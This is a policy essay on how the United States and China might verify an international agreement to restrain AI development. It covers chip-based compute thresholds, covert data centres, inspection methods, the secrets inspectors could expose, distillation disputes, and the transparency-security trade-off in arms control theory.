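# Why major powers may refuse intrusive inspection of AI development, and what verification they might accept

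## What would have to be checked in an agreement to restrain AI?

In a restraint agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states agree to limit, pause or declare some part of AI development. The detailed drafts so far come from researchers rather than governments, and many are written with the United States and China in mind, since most of the leading developers work there. Such an agreement depends on verification, the process by which one party gains justified confidence that another is complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. The checks needed depend on what the parties have promised and what traces a breach would leave.

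### Why the proposals focus on chips

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Developers carry it out in data centres, buildings that house thousands of specialised chips and the power supply, networking and cooling they need. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Compute means both all this processing work, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the chips that do it. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a laboratory divides one stock of chips between serving customers, training stronger models and studying safety, so using more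 chips for one leaves fewer for the others.

A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett concludes that a state that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. A verifier therefore wants to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes.

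Compute is also the easiest ingredient to track. Baker and colleagues compared it with the alternatives and noted that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Chips are physical objects, and few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used alongside them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

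Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, which is what the parties care about, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take a tenth of that in between about seven months and two years. Some models also gain ability without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer. In *Proving the Negative*, a Canadian professor's article on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) accepts both objections but still defends verifying training compute in the near term, because a large run requires chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is complete. He treats training compute as a warning sign, which the parties would have to revise as the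 technology changes.

### Four kinds of promise

The lightest commitment is to declare large training runs. Each state may train whatever it likes, as long as it announces any run above an agreed size in advance. The verifier has to know which runs above that size took place and whether each one matches a declaration, but not what the model is for or how well it performs. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap but still a useful one, because it reduces the danger of surprise while both sides continue development.

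A cap prohibits training runs above the threshold. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The verifier would need a reliable count of the operations in each permitted run. It would also need to know whether several small runs are really one large run split into parts, because a developer can train an existing model further.

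How far the checking must reach depends heavily on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that name a ceiling, and the ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues, at the strict end, would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, and researchers in this field use it as a common unit.) Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a rule that strict would affect many university departments and small firms.

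A pause on frontier development, meaning work on models more capable than any that exist, would require still more checking. Gan's example is Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open. The chips keep running during the pause to serve customers and support safety research. The verifier has to establish, for years, that none of this activity is advancing the frontier, and has to detect any advance quickly. Gan uses the term "response window" for the time a state has to act on a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive, and in his model that window shrinks as chips accumulate during the pause.

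A promise to restrict research is the hardest to check by counting chips. Advocates of a long pause want such restrictions because algorithmic progress would otherwise undermine any compute limit. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The verifier must instead learn what people are working on, through means such as interviews, code reviews and informants. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, a small enough number to make this more feasible. A serious programme would also eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments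 fail at larger scale. The small number of researchers will help verifiers less as AI systems take over research work from people.

### A threshold of 10^26 operations

Daley offers a simple reference case. The United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and neither may carry out such a run unless it has declared the run and the agreed monitoring is in place. He gives no figure for the threshold. Suppose it is 10^26 operations, about ten times what the most powerful systems of 2024 had used, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

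Suppose also that each chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 manages in training after allowing for time spent waiting for data. Then 100,000 chips perform 4 x 10^19 operations per second and reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. A state with newer, faster chips would need fewer of them.

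The table lists these times alongside the outward signs of a site. The power and cooling figures for the three smaller sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and those in the top row are scaled up from them.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Power | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | about 100 megawatts | large cooling towers or water-cooled chiller plants |
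| 10,000 | 290 days | about 10 megawatts | the same kind of plant, on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | about 8 years | about 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | about 79 years | about 0.1 megawatts | nothing distinctive; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A site that can finish a threshold run in a month is therefore a large industrial facility. A data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the 100,000-chip site would use as much as about 100,000 homes. Epoch AI, a research group that maps these sites, estimates how much power each can use by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial photographs. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years,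 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an observer may have many months of construction to watch. Wasil and colleagues suggest that customs records could also expose a surge in chip imports beyond what a region's declared facilities need.

An observer can learn from all of this how much a site could compute, but very little about what it is computing. A hall of chips serving a chatbot looks much the same from outside as one carrying out a secret training run.

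### Declared sites and covert sites

Verifying the rule therefore involves two separate jobs. One is to show that declared sites, which a state has reported and opened to agreed monitoring, comply with it. The other is to find covert sites, which a state has hidden from the other parties.

At a declared site, the state may lie about a run, such as by reporting fewer operations than it used or passing off training as inference, or it may leave the run out of its declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a response called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier checks whether the register is accurate, and the two sides then work out whether the remaining unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

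In the running example, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 x 10^27 operations in a year, enough for more than twelve threshold runs. To rule out an undeclared run, a verifier has to account for about 92 per cent of the chip time. At a site with 10,000 chips, a threshold run would take four-fifths of the year, so the verifier only has to account for a little over a fifth of the chip time. But unexplained time adds up across sites. Engineers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, and ten sites of 100,000 chips with just 1 per cent of their time unexplained could together complete a threshold run. Monitoring therefore has to cover the links between sites as well as the chips inside them.

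A covert site appears on no register that the verifier could check, so the verifier has to search a whole country, and finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. The cheating state, though, must choose between hiding a larger site and hiding a smaller one for longer. A site with 100,000 chips needs to escape notice for only a month once it starts training, while one with 10,000 chips must stay hidden for most of a year. Scher and Thiergart would put more weight on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for secret buildings, because so few factories make them. Tracking works well for new chips but much less well for the millions that companies sold before any agreement began.

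Success at one of these jobs cannot make up for failure at the other. Baker and colleagues reason that a state intent on cheating will choose the route least likely to be detected, so an agreement is about as strong as its weakest part. Even perfect inspection of declared sites would achieve little if a rival could build a covert one undetected.

### Methods, from the least to the most intrusive

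Wasil and colleagues drew up an early and still useful list of ten methods, sorted by whose cooperation each requires. National technical means need no approval from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods need that state to let inspectors in. Hardware-dependent methods need rules on how manufacturers design chips, so that a chip can report its location or its use. This sorting shows which methods a government could use alone. Ranking the methods by how far each intrudes into the site helps in judging what a rival would tolerate.

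A state can first monitor another from outside, using its own "national technical means", such as satellites and signals intelligence, which don't require the other state's consent to entry. Scher notes that arms treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allow these methods and forbid the parties to interfere with them. Wasil and colleagues also include energy monitoring, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers, who are insiders but act without their government's permission.

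The verifier could also use devices at the site, such as security features in the chips themselves, taps on the cables between chips, or sensors that record power use. The owner has to trust that the device is not a spying tool, and the verifier has to trust that the owner has not tampered with it. Baker and colleagues think such devices could eventually work, but say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

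The last kind of check is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors at a data centre compare the chips' identifying numbers with the declared inventory, read activity logs and look for signs of tampering. Inspectors might come periodically or stay permanently. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request, and it is the main way for inspectors to enter a site its owner never declared. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits, such as shrouded equipment, closed rooms and restricted instruments. In Daley's reference case, a jointly governed technical body starts with narrow records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for managed access only when the evidence suggests a breach.

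This ranking is based on physical entry, which is an imperfect guide to how much a state reveals. A tap that reads the traffic between chips all year could expose far more than an inspector who spends an afternoon counting racks.

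## What could inspectors learn at an AI site besides compliance?

To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a verifier may ask how many chips a site has, how heavily they were used and what they were computing. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Collateral information is anything that monitoring reveals beyond whether the state complied with the rule.

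AI sites hold both secrets that inspectors might learn incidentally and secrets that they would need to learn to verify compliance. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of how new technology affects arms control, makes this distinction. Incidental information is easier to protect, because stricter rules or better instruments can reduce how much of it inspectors pick up. But a state that wants to prove it has no banned weapon at its military bases has to say where the bases are, and that gives its rival a list of targets.

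| Secret | How monitoring could expose it | Main harm | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | a copy made on site, or a device that reads traffic between chips | theft of the whole model | both company and state |
| Training methods | interviews, code reviews, detailed logs | theft, loss of a technical lead | the company first, then the state |
| Chip numbers and bottlenecks | inventories, usage records, power readings | a better estimate of national strength | mainly the state |
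| Customers' data | network taps, stored prompts and answers | commercial loss | mainly the company |
| Military and intelligence work | job records, closed rooms, sudden surges in use | targeting, a better estimate of national strength | mainly the state |
| Physical layout | a walk through the building | sabotage or targeting | both |
| Staff | interviews, daily contact with hosts | recruitment, followed by theft | both |

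### Weights and training methods

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It could be copied in about 17 minutes to a fast pocket drive that writes a gigabyte per second. An inspector couldn't do this just by walking between the racks, because making the copy requires access to a machine that holds the weights in readable form.

Monitoring equipment is the greater danger. Baker and colleagues write that network taps could reveal all the data that chips exchange. In another of their methods, the verifier reruns parts of a declared computation on separate, secured chips to see whether the results match, which requires putting the model, its code and its data on those chips.

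An inspector who left an AI site with a model's weights would have the model itself, a risk that missile inspections didn't carry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Even if an inspector had learned every detail of the SS-20, his government would still have needed factories and years of work to build one. The owner of a stolen model also keeps its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it can't be sure of getting every stolen copy back.

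Theft could also defeat the agreement. A state that copies its rival's best model gets the capability without training one, so a verifier watching for large training runs would have nothing to detect. Since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, a state short of chips might gain more from one stolen model than from a covert data centre.

A training method can be much smaller than a set of weights. The order in which a laboratory feeds data to a model, or a trick that halves the computation, may fit on a page, and an expert visitor could remember it. Vaynman uses the human inspector to explain "demonstrable control", the inspected state's ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to see for itself that the limit holds. The host can decide where inspectors go and how long they stay, and it can confiscate their notes, but it can't stop them looking around or find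 out what they remember. A fixed camera is easier to control because both sides can agree in advance on its resolution and line of sight.

Visiting inspectors could learn a developer's methods more easily than its model weights, since nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. The interviews and code reviews that Scher proposes would expose those methods most directly. Usage logs would reveal less, but the length of each training stage and the number of chips assigned to it would still help a competitor who already roughly knew the training method.

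### Chips, customers and military work

A rival can judge how strong a country is in AI, and where it is vulnerable, from a count of its chips and a record of when they fail or stand idle. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects each release to take a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A government that knew as much about every Chinese laboratory could work out which restriction would hurt them most.

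Beijing has reason to expect Washington to use what inspectors learn. On 16 November 2026 the United States said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Inspectors who compare chips' identifying numbers with a declared inventory might also use them to trace how particular chips reached China, exposing suppliers who broke American export rules.

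A verifier can't easily do without chip numbers, because compute accounting starts from them. The inspected state has to reveal how many chips it has, unless a device can do this accounting and report only the result.

Military and intelligence work raises a similar problem. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A log can be useful to a rival even if it omits the content of this work. If use of one block of chips jumps whenever a crisis begins, the rival learns which site matters in a war. Closing a room to inspectors hides the work inside but shows them that the room is important. The state can't leave such work out of the accounts either, because it could then hide a forbidden training run there.

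Baker and colleagues judge that past verification methods mainly had to avoid leaking security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. A government may therefore refuse access on military grounds even if the company that owns the building would allow it.

The company may worry more about its customers' data. People give AI models their contracts, medical questions and unpublished code, and a device that stores these exchanges for a verifier to recheck later would expose them all. The exchanges are also valuable as training material. Foreign actors have been buying logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Customers who learned that a foreign inspectorate might see their conversations could take their business elsewhere. The state would also object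 if its own agencies were among the customers.

### The building and the people in it

An inspector who walks through a data centre can see where the power enters, which pumps have no spare and where the guards stand. Satellite photographs show the cooling plant on the roof but very few of these details, which would help anyone planning sabotage or choosing targets for a strike.

Governments have objected to much less intrusive monitoring. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors. When the United States withdrew in 2020, one prominent argument for leaving was that Russia had been using the flights to gather intelligence, including on American infrastructure. Vaynman writes that many experts were sceptical of the withdrawal.

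Interviews could also help a rival decide whom to recruit. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, illustrates what one employee can take. According to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government.

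A jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

Ding didn't need an inspector's help, but interviews would put a rival's officials in contact with many people who have similar access. The officials could learn who knows what and who is unhappy at work. The host would have to assume that some of the interviewers were intelligence officers. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, and that both governments quietly accepted it.

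Both governments now also treat some company secrets as matters of national security. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the Google material, under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. A week later China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it act against foreigners whose theft of Chinese trade secrets endangers the country's "sovereignty, security or development interests" (Steptoe, *Sanctions Update*, 2026). Even if a company were willing to admit inspectors, the decision might therefore rest with its government.

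### Combining figures that look harmless

A rival can learn a lot by combining small facts, even without access to weights, code or interviews. Daley calls this collateral inference. A series of summary reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such reports with satellite images and data on power use, hiring, publications and chip deliveries to estimate when the next model will be ready.

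Suppose the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example reports just one number each month, the share of its chip time that went to training. The share stays at 10 per cent all winter, rises to 90 per cent in April and May, and falls back in June. At full use, the site could perform about 2.1 x 10^26 operations in the 61 days of April and May. A rival can work out that the site used about 1.9 x 10^26 of them for training and probably finished a large run around the end of May.

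The rival knew from the advance declaration that such a run was coming. It now has a good idea of how long the run took and whether it ended on schedule. If the site's power use also dropped for nine days in mid-April, the run may have broken down. If the company then starts hiring product testers while builders add cooling equipment outside, the rival can guess at a release date and the size of the next run.

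The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from the data later. It can't take back data it has handed over, and in five years a better analysis system might extract details of the training method from a power recording that looks like noise today. Daley concludes that a state must judge the risk of granting access by what future systems might infer, which it can't know.

Vaynman argued in 2021 that states used to have a fair idea of what they needed to hide, but once a rival can use AI to combine many sources, they can no longer tell which details are dangerous to reveal. The monitoring state can't easily reassure them, because showing what its analysis systems can do would reveal its own secrets. AI has improved greatly since then, which makes the worry more pressing.

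### Laboratory security and the copying accusations

How much inspection would add to these dangers depends partly on how well laboratories protect their secrets now. Outsiders have little evidence of how secure the weights are, since companies have good reason not to publish their defences. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool offered only to a limited group. Unauthorised use is a less serious breach than copying the weights. Ding's case suggests a weakness against insiders, since he uploaded files for about a year, but those files were documents rather than a model.

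American complaints about Chinese copying mostly concern distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the developer needs only a large number of the stronger model's outputs, not its source code or weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

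In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in a joint advisory that distillation campaigns formed "the core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and listed the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

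China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). Tom's Hardware cites a press report that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data for its own.

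Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese developers use distillation. For the article in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation in both research and industry. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. People disagree about how much of this breaks the rules and how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. An anonymous American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers, also anonymous, called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

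If the American account is right, some Chinese companies strongly want American models and are willing to disguise how they obtain them. This evidence does not show that any Chinese company has stolen a leading model's weights, or that it would use an inspection to try. Officials in Washington who believe the account will still be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near a system that stores prompts and answers.

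### Why the danger may be smaller than it looks

Outsiders already have some access to frontier sites. Suppliers install and repair equipment, cloud companies run the machines on which other firms train their models, and auditors check security and accounts. Moonshot's reliance on computers overseas suggests that a leading Chinese laboratory already entrusts some of its work to machines outside Beijing's control. If companies accept these risks to do business, they could perhaps accept a few escorted inspectors as part of an agreement.

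An inspector may pose a greater security risk than a technician. A technician who replaces a failed power supply doesn't need to see the usage logs, and he normally works for a company that would lose its contract if he stole anything. An inspector may need to see those logs, and he may work for a rival government that would reward him for stealing.

A rival can already learn some of what an inspection would reveal. Anyone can buy satellite photographs like those Epoch AI uses to assess the largest sites. Vaynman makes the same point about military bases, arguing that an inspection doesn't give away a base's location if commercial images already show it. Distillation also gives a rival some of a model's abilities without a visit, but Reuters notes that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of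 distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A rival that can query only a laboratory's public models also can't distill its unreleased ones.

The United States and China have different secrets to protect. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so their developers have little reason to fear theft of the weights. The largest American companies keep their weights private. China, which faces tightening export controls, has more to fear from an exact count of its chips. Washington might therefore care most about keeping inspectors' devices away from the weights, and Beijing about preventing a precise chip inventory.

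## Why does distrust block an agreement both sides would prefer?

Two rivals can both prefer a restraint agreement to a race and still fail to sign one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the usual explanation, that each expects the other to cheat in secret, is incomplete. A state that isn't building forbidden weapons can prove it by letting its rival look anywhere. The rival would then catch any cheating at once and could respond, so neither side would have to trust the other. Yet states rarely agree to limit their arms, and in 2016 they spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries, about 2.2 per cent of world output.

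Coe and Vaynman compare the failure to reach such an agreement to the puzzle of why wars happen. In principle, two states could negotiate the settlement that a war or an arms race would eventually produce, and both would be better off without the fighting or the arms buildup. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also reveal information that weakens the inspected state. They model this trade-off mathematically.

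### The model, step by step

Two states have a dispute. One, the inspected state, could arm in secret, and the other, the inspecting state, wants to prevent that. In each round the inspecting state either offers a way to divide what is in dispute or takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The inspected state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to pay for an attempt at arming, which has a small chance of success.

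Before the next round, the inspecting state gets some information about whether its rival tried to arm. If the rival is closed, the state relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites, which have some chance of detecting an attempt. If the rival is open, inspections and reports raise that chance, in the extreme case to 100%. The basic model leaves out false alarms, in which a state that hasn't tried to arm appears to have done so. Coe and Vaynman think a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished. False alarms could be a serious problem for an AI deal, since inference and training look much alike from outside.

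If the two states end up in a war or an arms race, openness may also help the inspecting state and hurt the inspected one, because inspectors may have learned which sites to target or whom to recruit.

Without a deal, the state that would have been inspected tries to arm, and it stays closed to protect its position in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman show in the appendix to their paper that it doesn't stay closed to hide the arming, since its rival expects it to arm anyway. A state may therefore have good reason to refuse inspectors even when it has no forbidden weapons to hide.

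In a deal, the inspected state promises not to arm and gets better terms in the dispute in return. The deal has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that detection must be likely enough to make cheating a bad bet. If the inspected state stays closed, this comes down to one inequality:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is how much better off the state would be with the new arms than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. On the left, S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and so the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward. The cheating state loses this reward if it succeeds, because its new arms then become known, or if it fails and monitoring detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. δ, which is below 1, discounts the future.

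An agreement needs more monitoring when a state can arm quickly or when the new arms would matter a lot. Coe and Vaynman argue, for example, that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra weapon changes less when a state already has a hundred. By the same reasoning, a secret training run slightly larger than many earlier ones would matter less than one that produced the first model of its kind.

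The deal must also meet a security requirement, which limits access. The inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or out-arm its rival than keep the deal. The inspected state can also abandon the deal by expelling the inspectors and then arming, which reveals its intentions but ends its exposure. A deal holds only if the total value of peace to both states at least equals what one could gain by exploiting its access plus what the other could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming.

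The model has three possible outcomes. In a closed deal, the inspecting state's own intelligence is good enough that neither state has to admit inspectors. In an open deal, that intelligence is not enough, but some level of access reveals enough to one state and is safe enough for the other. The third outcome is no deal, which occurs when every level of access that would reassure one state would endanger the other, even though both would gain from an agreement that both kept.

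Coe and Vaynman also consider the case where monitoring reveals nothing except compliance. A deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the inspecting state could respond. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would know at once that its rival had started to arm, and would respond just as it would have without a deal. Signing would leave it no worse off militarily, and both states would save the cost of arming for as long as the deal lasted. In this model, distrust blocks an agreement only when the monitoring needed to overcome it would harm the state that allows it.

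This result assumes that signing an agreement doesn't make a later response slower or weaker. That assumption is less certain for AI because, as Gan argues, the time available to respond may shrink during a pause.

### An example with invented numbers

In a simplified version of the paper's model, suppose a state that cheats gains 60 if it goes undetected and loses 40 if its rival detects the cheating. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the state gains 10 on average by cheating. At 0.6, the expected gain (0.4 × 60 = 24) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 40 = 24), so the inspecting state needs a detection probability of at least 0.6 to remove the average gain from cheating.

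Suppose also that the deal is worth 30 to the inspected state, but that by granting access it loses secrets worth 40 times the detection probability. At a probability of 0.75, the lost secrets are worth 30, which cancels the benefit. Both states can accept any probability between 0.6 and 0.75. The table shows what happens if the loss from access is smaller or larger.

| Cost of access | Highest detection probability the inspected state accepts | Result if its rival needs 0.6 |
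|---|---|---|
| 20 times the detection probability | any level, since even certain detection costs only 20 | a deal is possible |
| 40 times | 0.75 | a deal is possible between 0.6 and 0.75 |
| 60 times | 0.5 | no deal |

The gain from undetected cheating is 60 in every row. If it rises to 360, the inspecting state needs a detection probability of 0.9. A deal is then impossible if the loss from access is 40 times that probability, but still possible if it is 20 times.

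Outside monitoring can also make possible a deal that would otherwise fail. Suppose satellites and spies already detect cheating with a probability of 0.3, and the inspected state bears a cost only for the detection probability that access adds. Even at the highest cost in the table, it would then accept a total probability of 0.8, because access would add 0.5 and the cost would be 60 × 0.5 = 30.

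In the example, the inspecting state could compensate its rival for lost secrets by offering better terms. In the paper, however, the security limit comes from the inspecting state's own temptation to exploit what it learns. Better terms don't remove this temptation, because the more the inspecting state concedes to its rival, the less it loses by breaking the deal. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could carry out the monitoring and report only whether each state complied. Both states would then have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the rival's spies hadn't infiltrated it.

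### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is, which the model leaves open. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring is needed. The second, which they call integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is more likely to expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

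They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, which gave them 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970; few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships; states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology; agreements can work with intrusive inspections of a narrow field | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons; almost no agreements |

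Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only treaty they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Space technology entered the dead zone in the 1970s. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what most of the satellites were for. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered a civilian vehicle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

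A large AI data centre is easy to recognise, but its use is hard to determine because the same chips, software and staff can produce a customer-service model or a military one. A verifier checking a rule on the size of training runs doesn't need to tell the two apart. It needs to measure computation, which is easier than judging what a model is for but still requires information from inside the site.

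AI data centres also score high on integration, since civilian and military work may share a cluster. They therefore belong in or near the dead zone. The evidence for this is indirect. Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the 24 technologies because they left out those that only improve other weapons. They apply their theory to AI as a prediction, and the evidence for the dead zone itself comes from five cases.

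A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, rejects an AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency because checking advanced models would probably require access to algorithms and training data. This objection is strongest against rules about what a model can do. Counting the computing operations used would reveal less, although the count itself may be secret.

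The same chapter explains how governments can move a technology out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet military missiles and civilian space rockets stood on similar launch pads. Military planners moved the missiles into underground silos so they would survive an attack, which also made them easy to tell apart from the space rockets. Governments could likewise run military AI on separate hardware and networks. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that sets such standards for weapons. They don't propose it as a way to limit training, but keeping military work out of large training sites would also mean inspectors could learn less there.

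The trade-off may differ between China and the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a state that controls the press and whose armed forces run the relevant sites than for one whose affairs are mostly public and whose sites belong to civilian firms. On that basis, China would have more to fear. But American companies have more private model weights to protect, so the United States may be less willing to open its AI laboratories than its general openness suggests.

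### Leaders, followers and the fear of losing

Some people who expect AI to surpass human abilities believe the first state to build such a system could overwhelm its rivals before they caught up. If states believed this, the Coe-Vaynman calculation would change in three ways. A state would gain more from cheating secretly, so the inspecting state would need more monitoring. Inspectors would also gain more from stealing a model, so less access would be safe. But avoiding a race would be worth more to both states, so they might accept risks they would refuse in a deal over an ordinary weapon.

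Experts disagree about whether AI would give anyone such an advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker couldn't rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the great powers will reach major milestones too close together for the leader to exploit its head start, and that nobody will be sure how large a lead is or how long it will last.

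A mistaken belief can still block a deal. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, so they might attack a rival's AI programme to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen. He advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of its AI, but notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

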